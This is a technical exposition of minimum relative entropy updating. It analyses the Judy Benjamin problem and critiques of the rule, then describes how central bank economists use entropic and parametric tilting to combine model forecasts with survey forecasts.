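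Caticha's principle is to keep an old constraint unless new information has made it obsolete. If the 80% describes the die's throws in general, it and the average of 4.5 describe the same thing, so both constraints hold and a six should get probability 0.419. If the 80% comes from a glimpse of one hidden throw, the average no longer describes that throw, and a six should get 0.470.

New evidence can also show that the original constraints were incomplete. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, read Jaynes as discarding the distribution and starting again in that case. On their reading, he used maximum entropy only to choose a first distribution from knowledge of the physical process, which he then revised by conditioning, and he never proposed minimum relative entropy as a rule for updating.

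### The Judy Benjamin problem

Van Fraassen tested the rule on a story adapted from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, gets lost with her patrol during war games. The map has a Blue half and a Red half, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Before the radio fails, a duty officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area.

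The message says nothing about the two Blue areas, so only three probabilities matter: one-half for Blue and one-quarter for each part of Red. Let t be the new probability of Red. The message requires 3t/4 for Red Headquarters and t/4 for Red Second Company, leaving 1 − t for Blue. The relative entropy from the old distribution is

D = (1 − t) log[(1 − t)/½] + t log(t/½) + tK

where K = ¾ log(¾/½) + ¼ log(¼/½) = 0.131 nats

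K is the relative entropy of the new split within Red from the old one. Setting the slope with respect to t to zero gives

log[t/(1 − t)] + K = 0

so the odds on Blue are (1 − t)/t = e^0.131 = 1.140. The probability of Blue rises from 0.5 to 0.533, Red Headquarters gets 0.351 and Red Second Company gets 0.117.

Van Fraassen called the rise in Blue the "glaring feature" of the solution, and joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area was causing Judy's wishful thinking. The rise is larger when the odds are more extreme.

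| Odds on Headquarters, if in Red | Blue | Red Headquarters | Red Second Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.351 | 0.117 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.578 | 0.369 | 0.053 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.654 | 0.342 | 0.003 |
| Certain | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

Odds in favour of Second Company have the same effect on Blue.

### Why Blue never falls

The term tK is the part of the relative entropy that comes from changing the split within Red. It is proportional to the probability of Red, so Judy can reduce it by lowering that probability. Moving slightly away from 50:50 between Blue and Red adds almost nothing to the other part of the relative entropy, because its slope is zero at 50:50. A small reduction in Red therefore lowers the total whenever K is positive. K is zero only when the message repeats the odds Judy already had, so every other message raises the probability of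 Blue.

The same calculation works for any starting probabilities:

new odds on Blue = old odds on Blue × e^K

In the 1980s, Seidenfeld proved that using the rule to change a probability conditional on an event always makes the event itself less probable. Friedman and Shimony had already found this difficulty for averages, and Seidenfeld's result extends it to conditional probabilities.

Gaifman and Vasudevan call such updating "deceptive", meaning that it can lower the probability of some event but never raise it. If Judy knows this before the radio call, she should already think Red less probable than one-half, unless she is certain that the message will give even odds. Before the call, she would pay 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if she is in Red. After a message giving odds of 3 to 1, she would sell it for 46.7 cents. She loses 3.3 cents wherever she is, and no message would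 earn her a profit.

This argument only requires Judy to notice how the rule behaves and admit that the odds might not be even. Unlike the Friedman–Shimony argument, it doesn't require her to have probabilities for the possible messages, so it is harder to avoid by refusing to assign them.

Gaifman and Vasudevan also show how the rule behaves when someone can choose what to learn. A bag contains apples and pears, some of each expensive. A person who knows they are about to learn what fraction of the apples are expensive can predict, before hearing the number, that they will prefer a bet on a pear to a bet on an apple. If they ask about the pears instead, they will prefer the apple, even though the contents of the bag are the same.

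Using a different measure of information doesn't necessarily help, because Gaifman and Vasudevan's proof covers any measure that meets a few general conditions. One such measure replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio with the ratio itself, and it raises Judy's probability of Blue even further, to 0.556.

The rule does not have this defect when it reduces to conditioning or Jeffrey's rule. When the constraint is an average, whether the defect appears depends on the possible values. Someone who starts with a fair die and learns its mean will always lower the combined probability of 2, 3, 4 and 5, unless the mean is 3.5. Replacing the 6 with a 7 does not remove the problem, although Gaifman and Vasudevan say it does. The faces 2, 4 and 5 then have the same average as all six, and their combined probability always falls. Replacing the 6 with an 8 does remove it, because no smaller group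 of faces then has the same average as all six.

### What Judy learned

Most people say the message should leave the probability of Blue at one-half. Whether they are right depends on how the officer arrived at the odds. The table gives three possibilities, each of which makes Headquarters three times as probable as Second Company within Red.

| Basis for the officer's odds | Blue | Red Headquarters | Red Second Company |
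|---|---|---|---|
| Records show that three-quarters of patrols that stray into Red end up in the Headquarters area | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| A search of the Second Company area, which would miss a patrol there one time in three, found nobody | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Someone heard a noise that is three times as likely if the patrol is in Red Headquarters as if it is anywhere else | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
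| Minimum relative entropy | 0.533 | 0.351 | 0.117 |

The first three rows follow from Bayes's rule. In the third, the message lowers the probability of Blue, but the minimum-entropy rule raises it. The figure of 0.533 isn't absurd, but nothing in the story supports it over nearby values.

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, treat the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, which Judy can condition on. In their model, headquarters assigns probabilities to the four areas, and Judy initially considers every possible assignment equally likely. She assumes that headquarters would have sent a message of this form whatever odds it believed. She also trusts headquarters, so her own probabilities are the average of those it might hold. Grove and Halpern take the stated 3/4 to be accurate to within a small margin. Under these assumptions, the odds headquarters gives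 within Red are independent of the probability it gives Red as a whole, so Judy's probability for Blue stays at one-half whatever odds the message states.

The model supports the popular answer, although Grove and Halpern acknowledge that other assumptions were possible. For example, if headquarters could also have sent "you are probably in Blue", its decision to talk about Red would itself be evidence.

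While the paper was in press, Van Fraassen added an objection to the popular answer from the philosopher Peter Williams. If the officer becomes certain that Judy is not in Red Second Company, Judy can condition on that fact. Removing one of four equally probable areas raises the probability of Blue from one-half to two-thirds, the limit in the table of odds. If Blue stayed at one-half for every other message, its probability would have to jump when the officer became certain. Van Fraassen suggested that this might be the beginning of a justification for the rule.

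Grove and Halpern reply that the two messages differ. "If you are in Red, you are almost certainly in Headquarters" concerns only the split within Red. "You are almost certainly not in Red Second Company" also concerns the whole map, and headquarters is more likely to believe it if it thinks Red improbable. Applying their model to the second message gives two-thirds, as Williams found. Both sides can therefore be right, and continuity doesn't require rejecting the popular answer.

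### Defences of the rule

Defenders can also argue by counting. They divide the map into many small squares of equal area and give equal weight to every set of squares that contains three times as many from Red Headquarters as from Red Second Company. On average, about 55% of the squares in a set are in Blue, because the condition is easier to meet with fewer Red squares. This supports raising the probability of Blue, though not the figure of 0.533. The argument also assumes that all the sets are equally probable, which an officer who heard a noise in Red Headquarters would have no reason to accept.

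In *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, Vasudevan analyses Judy's case and proposes that users of the principle trust their informant to have left out nothing relevant. The earlier paper with Gaifman suggests why such trust favours Blue. Odds that apply only within Red matter less if Judy is probably not there, so the rule makes the message matter as little as possible. This makes the rule understandable, but trusting that the message was complete fits Judy's case poorly, since the radio failed before the officer could say more.

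In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2011) use Jeffrey's rule to defend the popular answer. If Judy decides that the message leaves Blue at one-half, she has new probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 for three exclusive cases, so the rule applies. They show that minimising relative entropy with the old and new distributions swapped gives the same result. After the swap, the penalty for changing the split within Red no longer depends on the new probability of Red. They also extend the approach so that some beliefs can be harder to change than others. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, gives a new example supporting their rule over Vasudevan's reading.

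Swapping the distributions still ignores how the officer arrived at his odds. It would leave Blue at one-half even if those odds came from a failed search of the Second Company area. Judy can get the popular answer just as easily with ordinary relative entropy by adding the constraint that Blue stays at one-half. The officer's remark that he doesn't know whether she is in Red gives some support for that constraint. Adding it also makes the assumption explicit, so anyone who disagrees can see it.

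### Deciding how to update

The forecaster should begin by asking what kind of news has arrived.

- **An event.** Condition on it, after checking whether the source would have been equally likely to report it under every outcome it leaves open.
- **A changed probability.** If the new probabilities cover exclusive cases, such as odd and even, use Jeffrey's rule.
- **A changed average.** Minimise relative entropy from the current distribution, and include every earlier constraint that still holds.

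A constraint on a conditional probability needs separate treatment because it does not specify the probability of the condition itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a hurricane a 30% chance of making landfall and, if it does, a 20% chance of being a major storm at the time. An expert says that the second figure should be 60%. Minimizing relative entropy under this constraint lowers the chance of landfall to 23%, although the expert never mentioned it. A forecaster who has no reason to change the 30% should hold it fixed. If the expert's opinion rests on new observations of the storm, the forecaster should consider what those observations imply about landfall.

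Several signs suggest that someone is misapplying the rule:

- A probability that the news did not mention has moved, and nobody can say why.
- That probability would have moved in the same direction if the news had been the opposite. Running the update with several possible messages will reveal this.
- Reversing the order of two updates changes the forecast, and the forecaster has not decided whether the earlier constraint still holds.
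- The source chose what to report, or stopped before finishing.
- Meeting the constraint requires a very large relative entropy. The current distribution may then be wrong in ways that the constraint doesn't describe, and the forecaster should reconsider the original assumptions before adjusting it.

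## Correcting an economic model's forecast with outside forecasts

Economists at central banks use minimum relative entropy to revise the forecasts of statistical models. A common model is the vector autoregression, which predicts several quantities, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, from the recent values of all of them. It captures how these quantities usually move together, but a quarterly model doesn't include last month's job losses. Professional forecasters take such news into account, but they publish forecasts for only a few quantities. In 2005 John Robertson, Ellis Tallman and Charles Whiteman brought entropic tilting into economic forecasting to combine model forecasts with outside ones. This method changes the model's predictive distribution as little as possible, measured by relative entropy, so that it agrees with the outside forecast.

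### Reweighting simulated futures

The model's forecast usually takes the form of several thousand simulated futures, called draws. Each draw is a complete path for every quantity over the next few quarters, and all draws start with equal weight. The forecaster picks a quantity y, such as next year's inflation, and takes a target mean m from the outside source. The new weight of draw i is

wᵢ = exp(γyᵢ) / (exp(γy₁) + exp(γy₂) + …)

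This is the exponential form from the die problem, with simulated futures in place of faces. As with the die's weight, a computer finds γ by minimizing a single function:

exp(γ(y₁ − m)) + exp(γ(y₂ − m)) + …

At the minimum, the weighted mean of y equals m. A forecaster who needs an unweighted sample can pick draws with replacement, with probability proportional to their weights.

Suppose a model produces only five draws, each with a value for inflation and one for the interest rate. The table shows the draws' weights before and after tilting them to match two different means for inflation.

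| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (%) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | |
| Interest rate (%) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | |
| Original weights (mean inflation 2.0) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 5.0 |
| Tilted to mean 2.4 | 0.071 | 0.109 | 0.167 | 0.257 | 0.396 | 3.7 |
| Tilted to mean 2.9 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.139 | 0.833 | 1.4 |

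For a mean inflation rate of 2.4%, γ is 0.86, so each extra half a percentage point of inflation multiplies a draw's weight by 1.54. Although the outside forecast did not cover interest rates, the mean interest rate rises from 3.0% to 3.3% because draws with higher inflation tend to have higher interest rates.

The effective number of draws is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the actual number when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 as the weight concentrates on a single draw. A target of 2.9% is still within the range of the draws, but the resulting forecast depends almost entirely on draw 5.

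If the draws follow a normal distribution, tilting moves the mean of any linked quantity z by

(covariance of z and y / variance of y) × (change in the mean of y)

and leaves every variance as it was. If the forecaster also sets the variance of y to zero, the result is the same as treating the outside forecast as data.

### Tilting to forecasts of the current quarter

Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2014), in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts*, tested the method on US data from 1988 to 2013. Their model covered four quantities and produced 5,000 draws each quarter. Where later revisions mattered, they used the figures published at the time. They tilted the current quarter's mean to the median response in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, then evaluated the forecasts for that quarter and the next four. The table gives the change in root mean squared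 error, a measure of the typical size of a forecast error, when they tilted each quantity separately. Quarter 1 is the current quarter.

| Quantity | Quarter 1 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −34% | −5% | +1% |
| Unemployment rate | −36% | −18% | −10% |
| Inflation | −14% | −4% | −3% |
| Three-month interest rate | −67% | −17% | −8% |

The gains last longer for unemployment and interest rates because these change slowly. In late 2008, for example, the model's correlation between one quarter and the next was 0.76 for unemployment but only 0.20 for GDP growth. News about this quarter's growth therefore barely changed the model's forecast for a year later.

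Tilting improves a forecast only if the outside forecast is more accurate than the model's own. Krueger and colleagues also tilted to specialised models that use monthly data. For unemployment and interest rates, these models were more accurate than the survey, and tilting to them helped more than tilting to the survey. The specialised inflation model had a larger current-quarter error than the original model over the full period (0.985 against 0.939), and tilting to it made the inflation forecasts slightly worse in all five quarters.

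The researchers also tried matching a variance, which they calculated from the survey's last 20 errors. They compared whole distributions using the continuous ranked probability score, which penalizes the gap between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the outcome. Adding the variance improved this score from 0.154 to 0.070 for the current quarter's interest rate, but usually improved it only slightly for later quarters.

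### Tilting to long-run forecasts

A model's long-run forecasts tend towards the averages in its historical data. Tallman and Zaman (2018), in *Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts with BVAR Forecasts Using Relative Entropy*, tilted a model to the survey's long-run and current-quarter forecasts. They repeated this every quarter from 1994, using the data available at the time, and forecast up to 20 quarters ahead. The table shows how adding the long-run targets to a model already tilted to the current quarter changed the mean squared error of forecasts made from 1994 to 2006.

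| Quantity | Quarter 4 | Quarter 6 | Quarter 10 | Quarter 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −4% | −9% | +5% | +2% |
| Consumer price inflation | −14% | −32% | −54% | −54% |
| Unemployment rate | +1% | −6% | −10% | −7% |
| Federal funds rate | +11% | +7% | −21% | −38% |

The inflation gains are large because the model, estimated on data going back to 1959, forecast much higher long-run inflation than the survey's respondents. When Tallman and Zaman started the model's data in 1985, its long-run inflation forecast fell and the gains shrank. With this later start, the long-run targets lowered the mean squared error for inflation over 1994 to 2016 by at most 15%, and raised it for unemployment by 16% to 22% in quarters 4 to 8. The increases for unemployment were not statistically significant.

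The federal funds rate, the main US policy interest rate, became harder to forecast in quarters 4 and 6. A target for a distant quarter also changes the forecast for every earlier quarter, through correlations the model estimated from past data, so the path to the target can be wrong even when the target is right.

Tallman and Zaman also tried building the same long-run survey forecasts into a second model's assumptions before estimating it, and tilted that model only to forecasts for the current quarter. The two approaches were about equally accurate overall, though the second did better on the federal funds rate in quarter 4 and worse on GDP growth in quarter 6. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the survey's information rather than the method of adding it.

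### Matching a survey's whole distribution

The survey also publishes its respondents' probabilities for each bin of growth and inflation. With one set of bins, tilting reduces to Jeffrey's rule. Suppose 60% of a model's draws have inflation above 2% and the survey gives that range a probability of 50%. The forecaster multiplies the weight of every draw above 2% by 5/6 and of every other draw by 5/4. With several sets of bins, the forecaster adjusts the weights to match each set in turn and repeats the cycle until the weights settle.

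In a 2022 Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, Clark and colleagues found no consistent gain from matching a forecast to the survey's probability bins. Their starting forecast was already centred on the survey's single-number forecasts, and its spread came from the survey's past errors. For GDP growth from 1992 to 2022, matching the bins changed the errors by about 1% or less. For inflation, it made the forecasts 3% to 5% less accurate. The averages implied by the inflation bins were often higher than the single-number forecasts, at a time when inflation kept turning out lower than expected.

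For 2009 to 2016, the bins improved forecasts of GDP growth by about 5%. They implied lower growth than the single-number forecasts did, which was more accurate because the recovery from the financial crisis was slow. So even this gain came largely from a more accurate central forecast.

Clark and Mertens (2025), in *Entropic Tilting of Forecasts to SPF Histograms*, reached a more favourable result with a starting model that used no survey forecasts. They tilted its forecasts to match the survey's bin probabilities for growth, unemployment and inflation, and compared the results with outcomes from 1996 to 2025. At medium horizons, tilting reduced the typical error by about 20% for unemployment, 10% for inflation and for interest rates, and 2% for GDP growth. The unemployment gain was not statistically significant. The improvement came almost entirely from the years around the 2008 recession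 and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In calmer periods the untilted model did as well or better.

The two studies are compatible. A survey helps when it contains information the model lacks, and that information is mostly about where the economy is heading. Clark and colleagues had already included it in their starting forecast, so the bins could improve only the forecast's spread and shape.

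Correcting a forecast's centre usually matters more than correcting its spread, as relative entropy shows. Suppose the right forecast is a normal distribution. A forecast with the right spread but a centre one standard deviation away has an expected logarithmic penalty 0.50 nats higher. If the centre is right but the standard deviation is 25% too large, the penalty is only 0.04 nats higher. A survey can therefore improve a forecast greatly by correcting a badly placed mean, but adjusting a spread that is already reasonable adds little.

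Bins also describe a spread only coarsely. Clark and colleagues tilted a constant-volatility version of their model to yearly bin probabilities from their better model, in which volatility varies. The tilted forecasts were still much less accurate than the better model's own, so yearly bins lose much of the information that matters for quarterly forecasts, even when they come from a good source.

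Clark and Mertens found, however, that the shape of the survey's distribution helps. When they matched only the median of each set of bins, the gains were smaller, and the single-number forecasts of interest rates got worse at most horizons. Matching the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles recovered most of the benefit of the full bins. They placed each median at the midpoint of its bin, so it may not move when the outlook changes a little. The comparison is therefore not quite a test of a mean against a distribution.

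### How tilting fails

Reweighting cannot add futures that the model did not simulate. In the five-draw example, no set of weights gives a mean of 3.2%, so the search for γ never converges. With many targets, even a large sample can have gaps. Clark and Mertens had up to 250,000 draws, but eight sets of ten bins have 100 million combinations. They calculated the weights as if every combination had a tiny probability, then used only the combinations that contained draws, so the result may not match the survey's probabilities exactly.

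Even when the outside forecast lies within the range of the model's draws, tilting can put most of the weight on a few of them. At the end of 2008, the survey's forecast for GDP growth that quarter was −2.94%, far below the model's. When Krueger and colleagues tilted all four quantities at once to the survey's means and variances, ten of the 5,000 draws received 55% of the weight, so the effective number of draws was at most 32. Simulating extra draws in the tails spread the weights more evenly but did not improve accuracy. The concentration seems to have done little harm in their sample, but it would have left very few draws for estimating the probability of a rare event.

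The tilted distribution can also have an odd shape. With the growth target of −2.94% and no variance target, the weights were proportional to exp(−0.39y), so a draw with growth of −6% counted about 49 times as much as one with growth of 4%. This piled up probability at the low end of the draws. Adding the survey's variance of 2.41 as a second target produced a bell shape, because the weights then fell off on both sides of the growth target.

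That variance was too small here. Growth turned out to be −6.55%, 2.3 standard deviations below the survey's mean. Krueger and colleagues found the same problem more generally when they checked how often outcomes fell inside intervals that should contain 70% of them. For the interest rate four quarters later, the intervals contained only 49% of outcomes after tilting to the mean, and 44% after tilting to the mean and variance. Adding the variance still improved the ranked probability score, because narrower forecasts score well when they are right.

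The logarithmic score gives a larger expected penalty to a forecast that is too narrow than to one that is too wide by the same factor. If a normal forecast has the right centre but half the right standard deviation, its expected penalty is 0.81 nats higher than that of the correct forecast, compared with 0.32 nats higher if its standard deviation is twice the right value. A forecaster who doubts the survey's variance should therefore increase it or leave it out.

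The effective number of draws and a plot of the tilted forecast reveal most of these problems. But only a record of past outcomes can reveal variances that are too small, because the forecast itself looks reasonable.

### Parametric tilting

Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf (2026), in the European Central Bank working paper *A robust approach to tilting*, propose replacing the reweighted draws with a smooth curve. They show that even modest changes can cause problems. Moving the mean of a normal distribution from 2.4 to 1.7 only shifts the curve, but the same move applied to a distribution with fat tails and a slight asymmetry produced two peaks, with no economic reason for either.

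Their curve is the skew-t distribution, which has a single peak and four parameters for its location, scale, asymmetry and tail thickness. The forecaster chooses the parameters that give the required mean, variance or skewness and otherwise keep the curve close to the model's forecast. The target can also be the mode, or most likely value, which is how central bankers often think of their forecast. Ordinary entropic tilting cannot target a mode directly because a mode isn't an expected value.

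Parametric tilting measures closeness in the opposite direction from entropic tilting. If p is the model's forecast and q the new one, entropic tilting minimizes D(q‖p), whereas parametric tilting minimizes D(p‖q), the same swap that Douven and Romeijn made for the Judy Benjamin problem. D(q‖p) is infinite if q gives probability to something that has none under p, so entropic tilting cannot leave the range of the draws. D(p‖q) instead penalizes q heavily for giving little probability to outcomes that are likely under p. The new curve can therefore extend beyond the draws, but it tends to keep a good deal of probability near the old forecast.

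Montes-Galdón and colleagues compared the methods on a forecast, made in the first quarter of 2020, of GDP growth at the end of that year. Their starting forecast came from a combination of models whose data did not yet reflect the pandemic. Survey respondents had begun to see its effects, and their forecast had a mean of −2.8% and a variance of 15.3. Actual growth was about −5%.

Entropic tilting produced misshapen distributions, whether the researchers imposed only the mean or both the mean and the variance. Parametric tilting gave a smooth curve each time. When they imposed −2.8% as the mean, the most likely value stayed close to the original forecast and the lower tail became much fatter. Adding the variance moved the most likely value closer to zero. When they imposed −2.8% as the mode instead, the curve leaned towards higher growth.

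These differences matter for policy because the same survey figure can mean "a recession is the most likely outcome" or "growth will probably continue, with a serious risk of collapse", and the forecaster has to decide which one the respondents meant. The paper compares only the shapes of the distributions for one quarter and reports no accuracy scores, so it shows that parametric tilting gives tidier forecasts but not whether they are more accurate.

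A forecast with a single peak isn't always better. Early in a pandemic, a forecast with one peak for a quick recovery and another for a long closure might be sensible. The paper accepts that theory can justify two peaks, and objects to those that arise only from the calculation. It also acknowledges that when entropic tilting fails, the target may be unrealistic, but argues that policymakers need a way to include unusual information in a crisis.

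Parametric tilting fits a curve to one quantity at a time, then resamples the model's original draws to match it. If the curve puts probability where there are no draws, resampling still cannot match it there. Sampling from the curve itself would avoid this problem, but it would not show how interest rates or unemployment should change along with growth.

### Combining several experts

The studies above use the average or median of a survey, which treats all respondents alike. In a 1996 article in *Management Science*, Myung, Ramamoorti and Bailey used maximum entropy to combine the predictions of individual experts who differ in skill and whose predictions may be related. They gave the event and the experts' predictions a joint distribution. The constraints on this distribution describe how accurate each expert's predictions are and how much the experts depend on one another. The combined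 forecast is the probability of the event given the experts' predictions.

Suppose two economists each predict whether there will be a recession next year, and each is right 80% of the time whether or not a recession follows. If these are the only constraints, maximum entropy gives a recession a starting probability of one half and makes the economists' errors independent. If both predict a recession, its probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94.

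| Known facts | Probability of a recession when both experts predict one |
|---|---|
| Each expert is right 80% of the time | 0.94 |
| The experts also agree with each other 90% of the time | 0.83 |
| Recessions also occur in 10% of years, with nothing known about agreement | 0.64 |
| Recessions occur in 10% of years and the experts agree 90% of the time | 0.36 |

Two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would agree only 68% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time, the second prediction adds little to the first. When the experts disagree, their equal records cancel out and the probability returns to its starting value. If they disagree but one is right 80% of the time and the other only 60%, and nothing else is known, the better expert's prediction has a probability of 0.73.

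Economists who answer the same survey read the same data releases and often use similar models, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. An analyst who knows only each economist's accuracy and uses maximum entropy to choose the joint distribution of their errors will treat those errors as independent, and will therefore be overconfident whenever the economists agree.
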